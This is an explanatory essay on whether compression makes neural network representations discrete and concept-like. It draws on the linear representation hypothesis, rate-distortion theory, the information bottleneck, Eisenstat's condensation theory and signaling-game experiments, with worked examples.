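# Do Discrete, Concept-Like Features Emerge When Neural Representations Are Compressed?

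## What would count as a discrete, concept-like feature?

A discrete, concept-like feature is a part of a neural network's internal activity that takes only a few separate values and tracks one describable category, such as "this text is about a cat". The usual design of a neural network does not require such features, because a network computes with numbers that can vary smoothly and could spread what it has learned across them in gradual, tangled ways. Yet researchers often find parts of trained networks that behave like separate concepts. One proposed explanation is compression. A system with too little room for every detail of its input may do best to sort the input into a limited number of kinds. Whether this explanation holds depends on what "discrete", "concept" and "compression" mean, and each word has more than one meaning in the literature.

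### Activations and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units called neurons. For a given input, every neuron computes one number, its activation. The vector of all the activations in a layer is that layer's representation of the input. This vector is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, so a layer of a large language model represents an input as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how one layer's activations produce the next layer's. Developers choose the task and the training procedure, but they don't choose what any particular neuron responds to.

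Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. This made it hard to find concepts in single neurons, so researchers turned to directions in activation space, which are fixed patterns across many neurons.

A feature is a property of the input that a representation encodes, such as whether a text is a question. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and a representation is roughly a weighted sum of these directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write this as

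f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + zₘ(x)aₘ

where x is the input, f(x) the vector of activations, zᵢ(x) the value of feature i for that input, and aᵢ the feature's direction.

Suppose that a layer has three neurons, that the direction for "cat" is (2, 1, 0) and that the direction for "happy" is (1, 1, 1). A text that is wholly about a cat (value 1) and mildly happy (value 0.5) then produces

1 × (2, 1, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 1, 1) = (2.5, 1.5, 0.5).

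The first two neurons respond to both features, so neither represents only "cat". Subtracting the second activation from the first still gives the value of "cat", 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, and the result would be the same for a miserable text. A fixed weighted sum that reads out a feature like this is a linear probe. Garg and colleagues use a similar pair of features to show that the two directions need not be at right angles. The probe for "cat" only has to give zero along the "happy" direction.

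Word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word, became famous for arithmetic such as king − man + woman = queen. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) later popularised the general claim that networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of this claim (all the features a network uses are directions) from a weak one (some are). Several counterexamples count against the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover a given counterexample. Even the word arithmetic is unreliable. One well-known set of embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but under 30% in a larger one. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linearity is definite only if it specifies the network, layer,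 feature and set of inputs. Claims about discreteness need to specify these too.

### Sparse, linear and discrete

A code is sparse if only a few features are active for any one input. It is linear if the contributions of different features add up. It is discrete if it takes a limited number of separate values, with few cases in between. A weather station with two neurons, one for rain and one for wind, illustrates how a code can have some of these properties without the others.

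| Code | Sparse | Linear | Discrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of rain and speed of wind, in a place where most days are dry and still | yes | yes | no |
| The same, with each number rounded to 0 or 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| The rounded code, on a coast where it rains and blows nearly every day | no | yes | yes |
| The rounded code in the dry place, with days of both rain and wind moved from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) | yes | no | yes |

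The last code is not linear because the directions for rain, (1, 0), and wind, (0, 1), add up to (1, 1). The move to the coast changes the weather but not the network, so sparsity depends on the inputs as well as the code.

A feature can be part of a sparse code, or be linearly readable, without being discrete. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe sparse coding as approximating a vector x by Dz, where the columns of D are a dictionary of directions and most entries of z are zero. The nonzero entries can take any positive value, so a sparse code can be entirely continuous. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, distinguish presence-coding features, which mark whether something is there, from value-coding features, which carry a quantity. They trained a small network to judge the direction from one American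 city to another. A linear probe then recovered the coordinates of cities it had not been trained on, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect). Latitude is linearly readable but continuous, so a successful linear probe is not evidence that a feature is discrete.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) similarly argues that "linear" should mean that features combine by addition and that a more intense feature has a longer vector. A feature that meets both conditions may still lie along a curve or surface instead of a single line.

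### Four kinds of compression

"Compression" is just as loose a word; *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) applies it to a multitude of ways of encoding information in fewer dimensions. Four pressures matter for discreteness:

- Fewer dimensions: a layer has fewer neurons than there are features to encode.
- Fewer bits: something limits how much information the representation can carry about the input.
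- Fewer active features: training or analysis penalises the use of many features at once.
- A smaller network: the whole network has fewer weights, or training keeps the weights small.

These pressures can conflict. Prieto and colleagues trained networks to compress a record of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage into a shorter vector, in one case of 1,000 numbers. That vector has a tenth as many dimensions, but at the common precision of 32 bits per number it takes 32,000 bits, while the original record takes only 10,000, one per word. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, has many more dimensions than the layer it describes and reduces only the number of active features. An argument about one pressure therefore does not carry over to another. Rate-distortion theory, for example, relates the bits kept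 to the error accepted, so its results do not directly apply to the number of neurons.

### Five criteria

Studies that report concept-like features have tested quite different things. Five criteria cover most of these tests, listed here by how much a positive result would establish, from least to most.

1. Clusters. The activations for different inputs fall into separate groups with little between them. The days of the week would fail if, to take an example from Anthropic, "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday.
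2. On or off. A single feature is either absent or present at about one strength. A direction for "furriness", the example in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), would fail if it registered a poodle as somewhat furrier than a greyhound.
3. A describable category. The feature is active when the category is present and inactive when it is absent. Anthropic splits this into specificity, the chance that the category is present when the feature fires, and sensitivity, the chance that the feature fires when the category is present.
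4. A predicted effect. When researchers change the feature, the network's behavior changes as the label predicts.
5. Reuse by rule. The network combines the feature with others in a systematic way, so that "dog" makes the same contribution to "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" while the representation keeps track of who bites whom.

A feature can meet a later criterion and fail an earlier one. The city network's coordinates match a describable property, and accuracy fell from 98% to 22% when Prieto and colleagues removed them. These coordinates are concept-like but not discrete, because they form no clusters and have no off state.

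The step that studies most often skip is showing that a feature that matches a category also has an effect. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a model that refuses some requests. If activations in one layer predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but an earlier layer might be causing both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then they affect refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that these activations are the only mechanism, or that the effect would hold for new kinds of prompt.

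The category criterion also has a weakness, because researchers choose the category. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for "black stone" and "white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. The network had encoded the board clearly, but in terms the first probes did not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. By that definition, a feature without an obvious label may still be a concept, though this is much harder to show.

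Reuse by rule is the hardest criterion to meet. Adding the features for "dog", "bites" and "man" gives the same result for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", so the network also needs a way to attach each noun to its role. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) offers evidence that learning can produce symbolic structure in networks without built-in symbols.

### Spontaneous and imposed discreteness

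Discreteness is imposed when the architecture, the analysis or the loss (the score that training minimises) requires it, and spontaneous otherwise. Sharkey and colleagues mention imposing it deliberately by forcing a network's activations into a discrete code from the start. Such a network has separate states whatever it learns, but whether those states match categories is an open question. Only spontaneous discreteness could show that compression produces discrete units by itself.

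Even then, the discreteness may have a source other than compression, such as inputs that already fall into kinds. Prieto and colleagues give a clear case of inherited structure, though it is a circle rather than clusters. Their word-compressing network arranged the twelve months in a ring, but so did principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, when they applied it to the raw word records without a network. The ring appears because "January" shares more passages with "December" than with "August". Anyone who finds clusters in a network can analyze its inputs in the same way to see whether the clusters are already there.

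The task itself can also make features discrete. A network that must pick one of ten labels performs better if its activations form ten groups. Language models are an especially difficult case because their inputs and outputs are discrete before training begins. They read and predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list.

A third source is the method of analysis. Hindupur and colleagues show that each sparse autoencoder design assumes a particular arrangement of concepts in activation space and misses concepts that don't fit it. Two common designs assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest, and another assumes that every concept occupies the same number of dimensions. Joshi and colleagues warn that labelling features can also impose meaning on arbitrary clusters, and point out that automated scores for the quality of a feature's description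 can be high even for random structure.

### Symbols as by-products of compression

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) presents an early and strong form of the claim. It describes an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode the record. The compressor, which could be a neural network that predicts observations, "will automatically create internal representations or symbols" for things that repeat often. For example, the sun comes up every day, so a short, reusable code for daylight takes less space than the raw data of each morning. Similarly, after encountering many faces, the compressor may hold a prototype face and need to encode only how each new face differs from it.

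This argument about bits gives a good reason to expect reusable parts, but much less reason to expect on-off ones. Schmidhuber allows a symbol to be a pattern across several feature detectors, and a pattern for daylight could grow stronger as the morning gets brighter. For faces, the shortest code might combine one fixed prototype with deviations that vary by degree. The repetition that makes a symbol useful is also a property of the data, since day would alternate with night even if nobody compressed anything. The same difficulty affects the more recent example of the Othello network, which *Large Language Models and Emergence* cites as a possible case of emergence through compression because it formed a compact model of the board from legal moves alone. Every square on an Othello board is empty, black or white, so the separate states could have come from the game rather than from compression.

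### When does a network have a concept?

*Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (Räz, 2022) examines what it means for a deep neural network (DNN), one with many layers, to have a concept. It adopts an undemanding view, on which having a concept means having certain abilities and doesn't require consciousness. A concept has an extension, which is the set of things it applies to, and a meaning, which includes its links to other concepts. For example, a cat is an animal, has four legs and usually has fur. A network that responds similarly to many cats has captured part of the concept's extension, but to capture its meaning the network must also represent some of these links.

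Researchers identify concepts almost entirely through examples, but the same examples can fit more than one concept. One method, network dissection, compares the image regions that most strongly activate a neuron with regions that a separate program has labelled. It found an airplane detector in a network trained to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars. The training labels did not include airplanes, so this is good evidence that the network formed the feature itself. But a region that contains an airplane also contains a tube with wings, so the neuron might be detecting either. The method also chooses from a fixed list of labels, so if the right one is missing, even the best match is wrong. Another method lets researchers define a concept with their own examples and random counterexamples, then finds the direction that best separates the two. This avoids the fixed list, but the examples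 can still fit several concepts. Räz concludes that networks may well represent some relations between concepts, but that our ability to identify those concepts is severely limited.

Räz also considers how concepts in a layer compete for finite space. Some polysemantic neurons might result from two concepts sharing that space. The paper compares this to color naming. Languages divide the colors differently, and their divisions closely match those predicted by the information bottleneck, an objective that keeps what predicts a target and discards other information about the input. Changing the number of color words changes the whole partition. If networks behaved this way, understanding one concept would require studying the full set. Räz cautions that color categories exclude one another and form no hierarchy, whereas a network's concepts may overlap and nest. Many successful networks also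 have more parameters than they need, so any compression in them might come from the randomness of training rather than a lack of space.

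## Why would compression produce discrete units?

The clearest reason to expect discrete units comes from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression. The theory concerns the fewest bits needed to describe something within a given amount of error. For many continuous quantities, the best description uses only a limited number of separate values, even though a continuous range is allowed.

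### Rate and distortion

The rate of a description is its mutual information with the original. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For an original X and a description Z, it is

I(X;Z) = Σ p(x,z) log₂ [ p(x,z) / (p(x) p(z)) ]

where p(x,z) is the probability that X has the value x and Z has the value z, and the sum runs over all such pairs. For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum. If X is a fair coin toss and Z is an exact copy of it, I(X;Z) is 1 bit. If the copy is wrong 10% of the time, it falls to about 0.53 bits, and if Z has nothing to do with X, it is 0.

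The distortion d(x,z) is the cost of describing x as z. A common choice for numbers is the squared error, (x − z)². Agmon (2022), in *Root Tracking for Rate-Distortion*, defines the rate-distortion function as the lowest rate that keeps the average distortion within a limit D:

R(D) = min I(X;Z), over all encoders p(z|x) for which the average of d(X,Z) is at most D.

The encoder p(z|x) is the probability of describing x as z, so the same x can have different descriptions on different occasions. Claude Shannon proved that a code for long sequences can come as close as desired to R(D) bits per item, and that no code can do better.

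For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) quantity with variance 1, the rate-distortion function under squared error is R(D) = ½ log₂(1/D), for D up to 1. One bit per item therefore allows an average squared error as low as 0.25.

### When the best description is discrete

The definition of R(D) lets Z take any value, but Rose (1994), in *A mapping approach to rate-distortion computation and analysis*, proved that under squared error the best description of a continuous quantity is discrete except in a special case, where it is continuous. *Rate-Constrained Simulation and Source Coding IID Sources* (2010) credits Fix with a related result: if the original has a bounded range, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, the best description uses only finitely many values.

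The special case arises when X has the same distribution as Z plus independent Gaussian noise with variance D. A Gaussian always meets this condition, because a Gaussian with variance 1 is the sum of two independent Gaussians with variances 1 − D and D. Its best description is therefore a narrower Gaussian, which is continuous rather than discrete. A number distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 cannot meet the condition, because adding Gaussian noise to anything would sometimes give a value outside that range.

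The reason there is nothing in between lies in the form of the best encoder. Finding it means minimising I(X;Z) + β × (average distortion), where a larger β puts more weight on accuracy. Agmon, Benger and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Slowing Down Near Topological Transitions in Rate-Distortion Problems*, give the condition that the solution must satisfy:

p(z|x) = p(z) e^(−βd(x,z)) / N(x)

where N(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. (This form measures information with natural logarithms.) Averaging both sides over x and dividing by p(z) shows that every value z in use must satisfy

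c(z) = Σ p(x) e^(−βd(x,z)) / N(x) = 1.

Under squared error, c(z) is so smooth that its values on any short interval determine it everywhere. If the description used every value in some interval, c(z) would equal 1 on that interval and therefore along the whole line, which happens only in the special case. Otherwise, c(z) reaches 1 only at isolated points, and the description can use only those points.

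This is spontaneous discreteness in a strict sense, because neither the objective nor the data need contain any groups. But the result is limited in two ways. First, the exception covers more than perfect Gaussians. Any quantity that already contains Gaussian noise with a variance above D has a continuous best description, and a smooth description of a nearly Gaussian quantity needs almost no extra bits. Second, the separate values need not match any category. The numbers from 0 to 1 do not fall into natural categories, so the points that describe them best are more like marks on a ruler than concepts.

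A Gaussian also shows that a compression method can impose discreteness. According to Cover and Thomas's *Rate Distortion Theory*, the best way to store one sample of a standard Gaussian in one bit is to record only whether it is positive, then reproduce it as 0.7979 or −0.7979. The output has only two values because one bit can distinguish only two. The average squared error is about 0.36, and coding many samples together, still at one bit each, could reduce it to 0.25.

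### How one center becomes two

Deterministic annealing, a clustering method that Rose and others developed, shows how separate values appear as compression loosens. It starts with β close to 0, where accuracy hardly matters, and raises β slowly, using each solution as the starting point for the next. The method is named after the slow cooling of metals, and β acts as the inverse temperature.

Suppose that X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the description can use two code centers, at y and −y. By the formula for the best encoder, the point +1 goes to the center at y with probability

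1 / (1 + e^(−4βy))

because the squared distances from +1 to the two centers differ by (1 + y)² − (1 − y)² = 4y. By symmetry, the point −1 goes to that same center with the remaining probability. Under squared error, the best position for a center is the weighted average of the points it represents. This gives

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−4βy)) − 1 / (1 + e^(4βy)) = tanh(2βy).

One solution is always y = 0, where the two centers coincide and the description carries no information. The curve tanh(2βy) has a slope of 2β at zero and then flattens out. If β is at most 1/2, the slope is at most 1, and the curve meets the line y only at zero. Once β passes 1/2, the curve starts out steeper than the line and crosses it again further along, so a second, better solution appears with two separate centers.

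| β | Centers | Chance that a point goes to the nearer center | Rate in bits | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 0.55 | ±0.50 | 75% | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | ±0.66 | 83% | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| 1 | ±0.96 | 98% | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 2 | ±1.00 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.001 |

The number of centers jumps from one to two, but their positions change gradually. Just above the threshold, the two centers are close together, and each represents a blend of both points.

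The data in this example had two values to begin with. A Gaussian with the same variance, 1, also has its threshold at β = 1/2, but above it the best description spreads out into a Gaussian with variance 1 − 1/(2β), which is 0.5 when β is 1. The pressure is the same in both cases, so the data determine whether it produces two points or a smooth spread. An algorithm limited to two centers would also split the Gaussian in two, but the discreteness would then come from the algorithm.

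### Hierarchies and their exceptions

As β rises further, each center can split in turn. For data along a line, a center becomes unstable when β exceeds 1/(2v), where v is the variance of the data it represents. Widely spread groups therefore split before tight ones.

Four equally likely points at −11, −9, 9 and 11 have an overall variance of 101, so the first split comes at a β of about 0.005. The two centers soon settle near −10 and 10. Each now represents a pair with a variance of 1, as in the example above, and splits only when β reaches about 0.5. Over this hundredfold range of β, the best description distinguishes the two pairs but not the members of each pair. A code for pictures might similarly separate animals from vehicles long before it separates cats from dogs.

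New values can also enter without a split. Agmon, Benger and colleagues computed the best descriptions of four points in a plane, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, using four fixed candidate values. As β rose, the number of values in use increased from one to four, one at a time, and the probability of each new value grew from zero. As β falls and compression tightens, the probability of a value shrinks to zero and the value drops out. This is called a support-shrinking bifurcation, where the support is the set of values in use and a bifurcation is a point where the number of solutions changes.

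In a support-switching bifurcation, the best description replaces one set of values with another. The coarser code's values then can't be obtained just by merging the finer code's values, so the codes don't form a hierarchy. Agmon notes that Rose's analysis assumed that the support only grows as β rises, and that this assumption can fail in problems with finitely many possible inputs.

### The information bottleneck

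Squared error is a poor guide to concepts, because a concept often groups things that look different but have the same consequences. The information bottleneck deals with this by judging a description by how well it predicts a target Y, such as the name of the object in a picture. The encoder minimises

I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z).

The first term penalises information about the input, and the second rewards information about the target. When β is near 0, the best description contains no information about the input. When β is very large, compression no longer matters.

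*The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (Agmon, 2023) gives the form of the best encoder. It matches the earlier formula, except that the distortion is now the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two predictions of Y, one from the input x and one from the description z. This divergence is zero when the predictions agree, so merging two inputs that support the same prediction adds no distortion, however different the inputs look.

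In one of Agmon's examples, X is a fair coin toss and Y is a copy of X that is wrong 30% of the time. Until β reaches 6.25, the best description does not depend on X. Above that value, it has two clusters, one for each side of the coin.

Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, explain where such thresholds fall. They define a phase transition as a value of β at which the current best encoder stops being a minimum, because some small change to it now improves the objective. This happens when

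β = 1/ρ²

where ρ is the strongest correlation between X and Y that the representation has not yet captured. Wu and Fischer allow any function of X and of Y in measuring this correlation, so it need not follow a straight line. For the unreliable copy, ρ is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, and 1/0.4² gives 6.25 again.

The change that most improves the encoder treats inputs of the same class alike and inputs of different classes differently. Wu and Fischer therefore tie each transition to the onset of learning one or more new classes. They conjecture that a problem with n classes has at most n − 1 transitions. They tested this in three settings:

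- Categorical data: with three possible inputs, three targets and three representation values, they found two transitions, exactly where the formula put them.
- MNIST, a set of handwritten digits: they used four of the digits and made some of the labels wrong on purpose. The method predicted three transitions, and the networks began to learn the classes in order of label noise, from the least noisy to the noisiest. The noisiest class appeared earlier than predicted.
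- CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object: with 20% of the labels wrong, the method predicted nine transitions. Several matched visible jumps in the accuracy of networks trained at different values of β, but the method seemed to miss some later jumps.

Wu and Fischer suggest that the mismatches come from the gap between the true objective and the approximation that networks can train on.

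These results are good evidence that distinctions between classes can appear abruptly as compression loosens, but much weaker evidence that compression creates the classes, because the labels were discrete from the start. A sudden rise in accuracy also does not show that a layer's activations take separate values. When X and Y are jointly Gaussian, so that the target is continuous, sharp transitions still occur, but these change the number of dimensions in the representation, as Agmon and colleagues point out, and each dimension is itself continuous.

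### From ideal codes to trained networks

All these results depend on a limit on the rate or a penalty for increasing it, and an ordinary network layer may have neither. A noiseless continuous layer generally has no finite rate. A number between 0 and 1 rounded to k binary digits can carry k bits, so without rounding there is no upper limit. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff Based on the Conditional-Distribution Perception Measure* (2024) notes that lossless coding of a continuous source is generally impossible. Shannon introduced rate-distortion theory for this reason. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* quotes his remark that transmission "to within a given tolerance" is what matters in practice for a continuous source.

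Without noise, squeezing the activations closer together does not reduce the rate either. If a layer halves every input, doubling the output recovers the input exactly. When the network adds noise, squeezing does reduce the rate. For example, if the activations are Gaussian with variance 1 and the noise is independent and Gaussian with variance 0.01, each activation carries about 3.3 bits. Halving the activations before adding the noise reduces this to about 2.4 bits. Preserving small differences between activations now takes more bits, so a compression penalty can discourage the network from preserving them.

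In a language model, the rate (the information a layer keeps about the text) is finite, because there are only finitely many texts of a given length. But if a noiseless layer gives every text its own vector, it keeps all the information about the text, whether the vectors form tight clusters or spread out evenly. Limiting the rate therefore gives no reason to prefer clusters.

Limited precision caps the rate, but the cap is usually very high. Prieto and colleagues' word-compressing network, for example, has 32,000 bits available. To make a network use fewer bits, the designer usually has to add noise, penalise information or round the activations coarsely. Agmon and colleagues mention evidence that the layers of trained networks approach the best trade-off in the information bottleneck, but for a noiseless continuous network, any such measurement depends on how much noise or rounding the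 researcher assumes.

Even with a real limit on bits, training may not find the best code. If the possible values of the description are fixed in advance, a search for their best probabilities can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally good. But a network must also learn where the values should lie. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Convergence of Discrete Schemes for Computing the Rate-Distortion Function* that optimising these locations makes the problem non-convex, so the search can get stuck. They add that the method Rose proposed for optimising the locations has no theoretical guarantee.

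The bottleneck is even harder to solve. In *The Lack of Convexity of the Relevance-Compression Function*, Parker, Gedeon and Dimitrov (2022) describe it as NP-complete, a class of problems with no known efficient general method. They also studied a close relative of the bottleneck on data from four overlapping Gaussian groups. Some encoders that were best for a fixed amount of information were not optimal for the weighted objective at any nearby β, so a procedure that only adjusts β would miss them.

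Deterministic annealing can also fail in a simpler way. The encoder formula multiplies by p(z), the current probability of a value, so a value that starts at zero probability is never used. Every subset of the possible values therefore has its own solution, and most of these are worse than the best one. Even a successful search slows down near a threshold. In the four-point problem of Agmon and colleagues, the number of steps rose about tenfold.

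These failures occurred in specialised algorithms on small problems. Networks learn differently, by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, but there is no reason to expect it to avoid the underlying difficulty. Failing to find clusters in a network is therefore weak evidence against the theory, which finding them would also support only weakly.

### Codes that smear meaning

Another objection is that networks do compress well, but good compression does not give meaningful units. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, illustrates this with a daily weather record. Suppose that half of all days are sunny, a quarter cloudy and a quarter rainy. Writing 0 for sunny, 10 for cloudy and 11 for rainy then gives the shortest possible record, at an average of 1.5 bits a day, with one code word for each day.

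If the three kinds of weather are instead equally common, the theoretical minimum is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits a day, but the same three code words use an average of 1.667. A code can do better only by encoding several days together. Five days have 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences, and eight bits are enough to give each one its own number, because 2⁸ = 256. This code uses 1.6 bits a day.

But none of the eight bits now corresponds to a particular day. If the sequences are numbered in base three, with sunny as 0, cloudy as 1 and rainy as 2, then cloudy, cloudy, rainy, sunny, cloudy is number 127, or 01111111 in binary. If the last day is rainy instead, the number is 128, or 10000000, so changing the weather on one day flips every bit. The code is discrete and more efficient than the first one, but no single bit means anything that a person would recognise.

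In rate-distortion theory, codes reach the minimum rate, R(D), only by describing long sequences together. Coding this way could reduce the mean squared error for a unit-variance Gaussian at one bit per sample from 0.36 to 0.25. The theory may predict a small set of values for each item, but the bits that an efficient code stores can mix information about many items.

This objection shows that compression alone does not guarantee readable units, but not that it strongly favours unreadable ones. In the weather example, giving each day its own code word uses only about 5% more bits than the theoretical minimum, so even a slight advantage from looking up one day at a time could outweigh the extra length. A code with three-valued digits would avoid the conflict by using one digit per day.

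### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation makes easy lookup the main objective. Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains the theory with an information desk whose clerks keep their answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The goal is to minimize the total amount of text that the clerk fetches, regardless of how much is stored.

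Suppose that the answers to questions A and B each take 15 pages, and that 5 of those pages are the same. The desk could arrange them in three ways:

| Arrangement | Pages fetched for A | Pages fetched for B | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| A complete notebook for each question | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| One notebook of 5 shared pages and two of 10 pages | 15 | 15 | 25 |

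The last arrangement is never worse than the others, and it puts the shared material in its own unit. Ordinary compression counts only total pages, and a single jumbled notebook would also total 25, so it gives no reason to prefer this arrangement.

In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables, unobserved quantities that help explain the observed ones. Answering a set of questions always requires reading at least as much information as the answers contain. When no more than that is needed, the condensation is perfect. Eisenstat proved that two nearly perfect condensations of the same questions must have latent variables that approximately correspond. If this applied to neural networks, it would be a reason to expect different networks to arrive at similar units.

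A perfect condensation does not always exist. One counterexample consists of two independent coin tosses and a third variable that records whether they match. Each variable contains 1 bit, any two together contain 2 bits, and all three together also contain 2 bits. For every lookup to be as short as possible, the notebook shared by all three would have to contain 3 − 6 + 2 = −1 bit, which is impossible. Demski adds that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and that its rule for fetching notebooks seems artificial. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat asks for less artificial examples and describes cases that fit the theory less well. For a random walk, which moves up or down by chance at each step, two good sets of latent variables may not match one to one, but a few variables in one set determine each variable in the other.

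The theory also explains why a representation would have separate parts better than it explains why those parts would take discrete values. In Eisenstat's main example, the latent variables are the biases of several dice, and each observation combines rolls of some of them. Each die has its own variable, but that variable is continuous. A network that condensed its information in this way could have a distinct unit for each concept without any unit being simply on or off.

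It is also unclear why an ordinary network would condense its information. A standard layer computes every activation for every input, so using more of them takes no extra computation. A penalty on the number of active features would give the network a reason to use fewer features, but this differs from limiting the number of bits.

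## Do discrete signals form when the channel is continuous?

Discrete signals sometimes form in a continuous channel, even when nothing limits how much information the channel can carry. The most direct demonstration uses a signaling game, in which one network sends a message and another acts on it. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that when the message is continuous, the two networks amount to a single large one. The message is then one of that network's hidden layers, so the game can show whether a hidden layer becomes discrete on its own.

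### A game with ten meanings

Lan, Chemla and Steinert-Threlkeld (2020), in *On the Spontaneous Emergence of Discrete and Compositional Signals*, built a game around objects with five graded properties, such as size and darkness. In each round, the sender receives a set of objects and one of ten rules, each of which picks as the target the object with the most or the least of one property. The message is a pair of numbers, which can take any values and reach the receiver without noise. The receiver combines the message with its own set of objects and outputs a description of the target. Training minimises the squared error of this description, so the loss does not reward clusters directly.

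The receiver had either the sender's objects in a new order or entirely different ones. With different objects, describing the sender's target would not help, so the message had to convey the rule. Some sets were strict, meaning each object was the answer to exactly one rule. In the other sets, an object could be the answer to several rules or to none.

To test for clusters, Lan and colleagues collected the trained sender's messages for 100 sets of objects under every rule. They ran a clustering algorithm that groups nearby points without using the rules, then labelled each cluster with the rule that had produced the most messages in it. The F1 score measures how well the clusters match the rules, and 1 is a perfect match.

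| Sets of objects | F1, same objects | F1, different objects | Targets found, same objects | Targets found, different objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, 10 objects | 1.00 | 0.90 | 64% | 60% |
| Not strict, 5 objects | 0.99 | 0.54 | 49% | 44% |
| Not strict, 10 objects | 1.00 | 0.99 | 33% | 32% |
| Not strict, 15 objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 28% | 28% |

Clear clusters formed even where the receiver found the target in only 28% of rounds. The receiver could also use messages that the sender had never produced. When Lan and colleagues sent the receiver the average of ten messages from one cluster, accuracy stayed close to its usual level in most conditions, but it fell from 44% to 29% in the condition with the weakest clusters.

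Lan and colleagues also looked for categorical perception, an effect known from human speech. People distinguish two sounds more easily when the sounds lie on opposite sides of a category boundary than when they are equally far apart within one category. When Lan and colleagues gradually moved a message from one cluster to another, the receiver switched fairly sharply between rules. This shows that the clusters have boundaries, but they left for future work the full test, which compares pairs of messages across a boundary with pairs on one side of it.

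The messages did not combine as phrases do. If they did, subtracting the message for "least dark" from the message for "most dark" and adding the message for "least big" should give the message for "most big". Using messages built this way cut accuracy by about 24 percentage points or more, to roughly chance. A small network that could learn any way of combining messages also failed on a property left out of its training, though it trained on only four others.

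These clusters are weak evidence that compression produces discrete signals, because the ten meanings existed before training. The sender received each rule as a list of ten numbers, with a 1 for the chosen rule and 0 for the others. When the receiver had different objects, the rule was also the only useful thing to send. The games with shared objects are more suggestive, because the sender could have described the target's five graded properties but sent the rule instead. Five properties don't fit easily into two numbers, so the message size may have caused this, but the study can't confirm it because every message had two dimensions.

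### How noise makes a signal binary

*Communications that Emerge through Reinforcement Learning Using a (Recurrent) Neural Network* (Shibata, 2017) describes an older experiment in which the meaning varies continuously. A sender and a receiver are on a ring. The sender detects the receiver's position and sends two continuous signals, one after the other. The receiver then moves, and both earn a reward if it stops close to the sender without overshooting.

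Without noise, the pair solved the task with signals that varied irregularly with position. When Shibata added noise to the signals during training, they became almost binary, and the two signals together indicated which quarter of the ring the receiver was in. Only the noise had changed, so this is much better evidence that a limit on bits can produce discreteness. The task also contributed to the discreteness, because the receiver needed to know only its rough position. Like the best points for describing a number between 0 and 1, the quarters are not natural categories.

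Semantic hashing, a method that Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Geoffrey Hinton developed for searching documents, shows why noise has this effect. It trains an autoencoder, a network that must reproduce its input after passing it through a small middle layer, to give similar documents similar short binary codes. *Understanding Dropout* (2013) explains that the method adds Gaussian noise to the total input of each unit in the middle layer. Each unit then applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which turns any input a into an output between 0 and 1.

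The noise pushes the outputs towards the ends of this range in three steps:

1. A unit with an input of 0 outputs 0.5. Noise of plus or minus 1 moves the output anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73, which spoils the reconstruction.
2. A unit with an input of 6 outputs 0.998. The same noise moves it only between 0.993 and 0.999, so the reconstruction hardly changes.
3. Training reduces the reconstruction error, so it makes the inputs strongly positive for some documents and strongly negative for others. The outputs end up near 1 or 0.

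An example in *A Showcase of the Use of Autoencoders in Feature Learning Applications* (2020) uses a ten-unit code and noise with a standard deviation of 16. The outputs are nearly binary, and a threshold makes them exactly binary.

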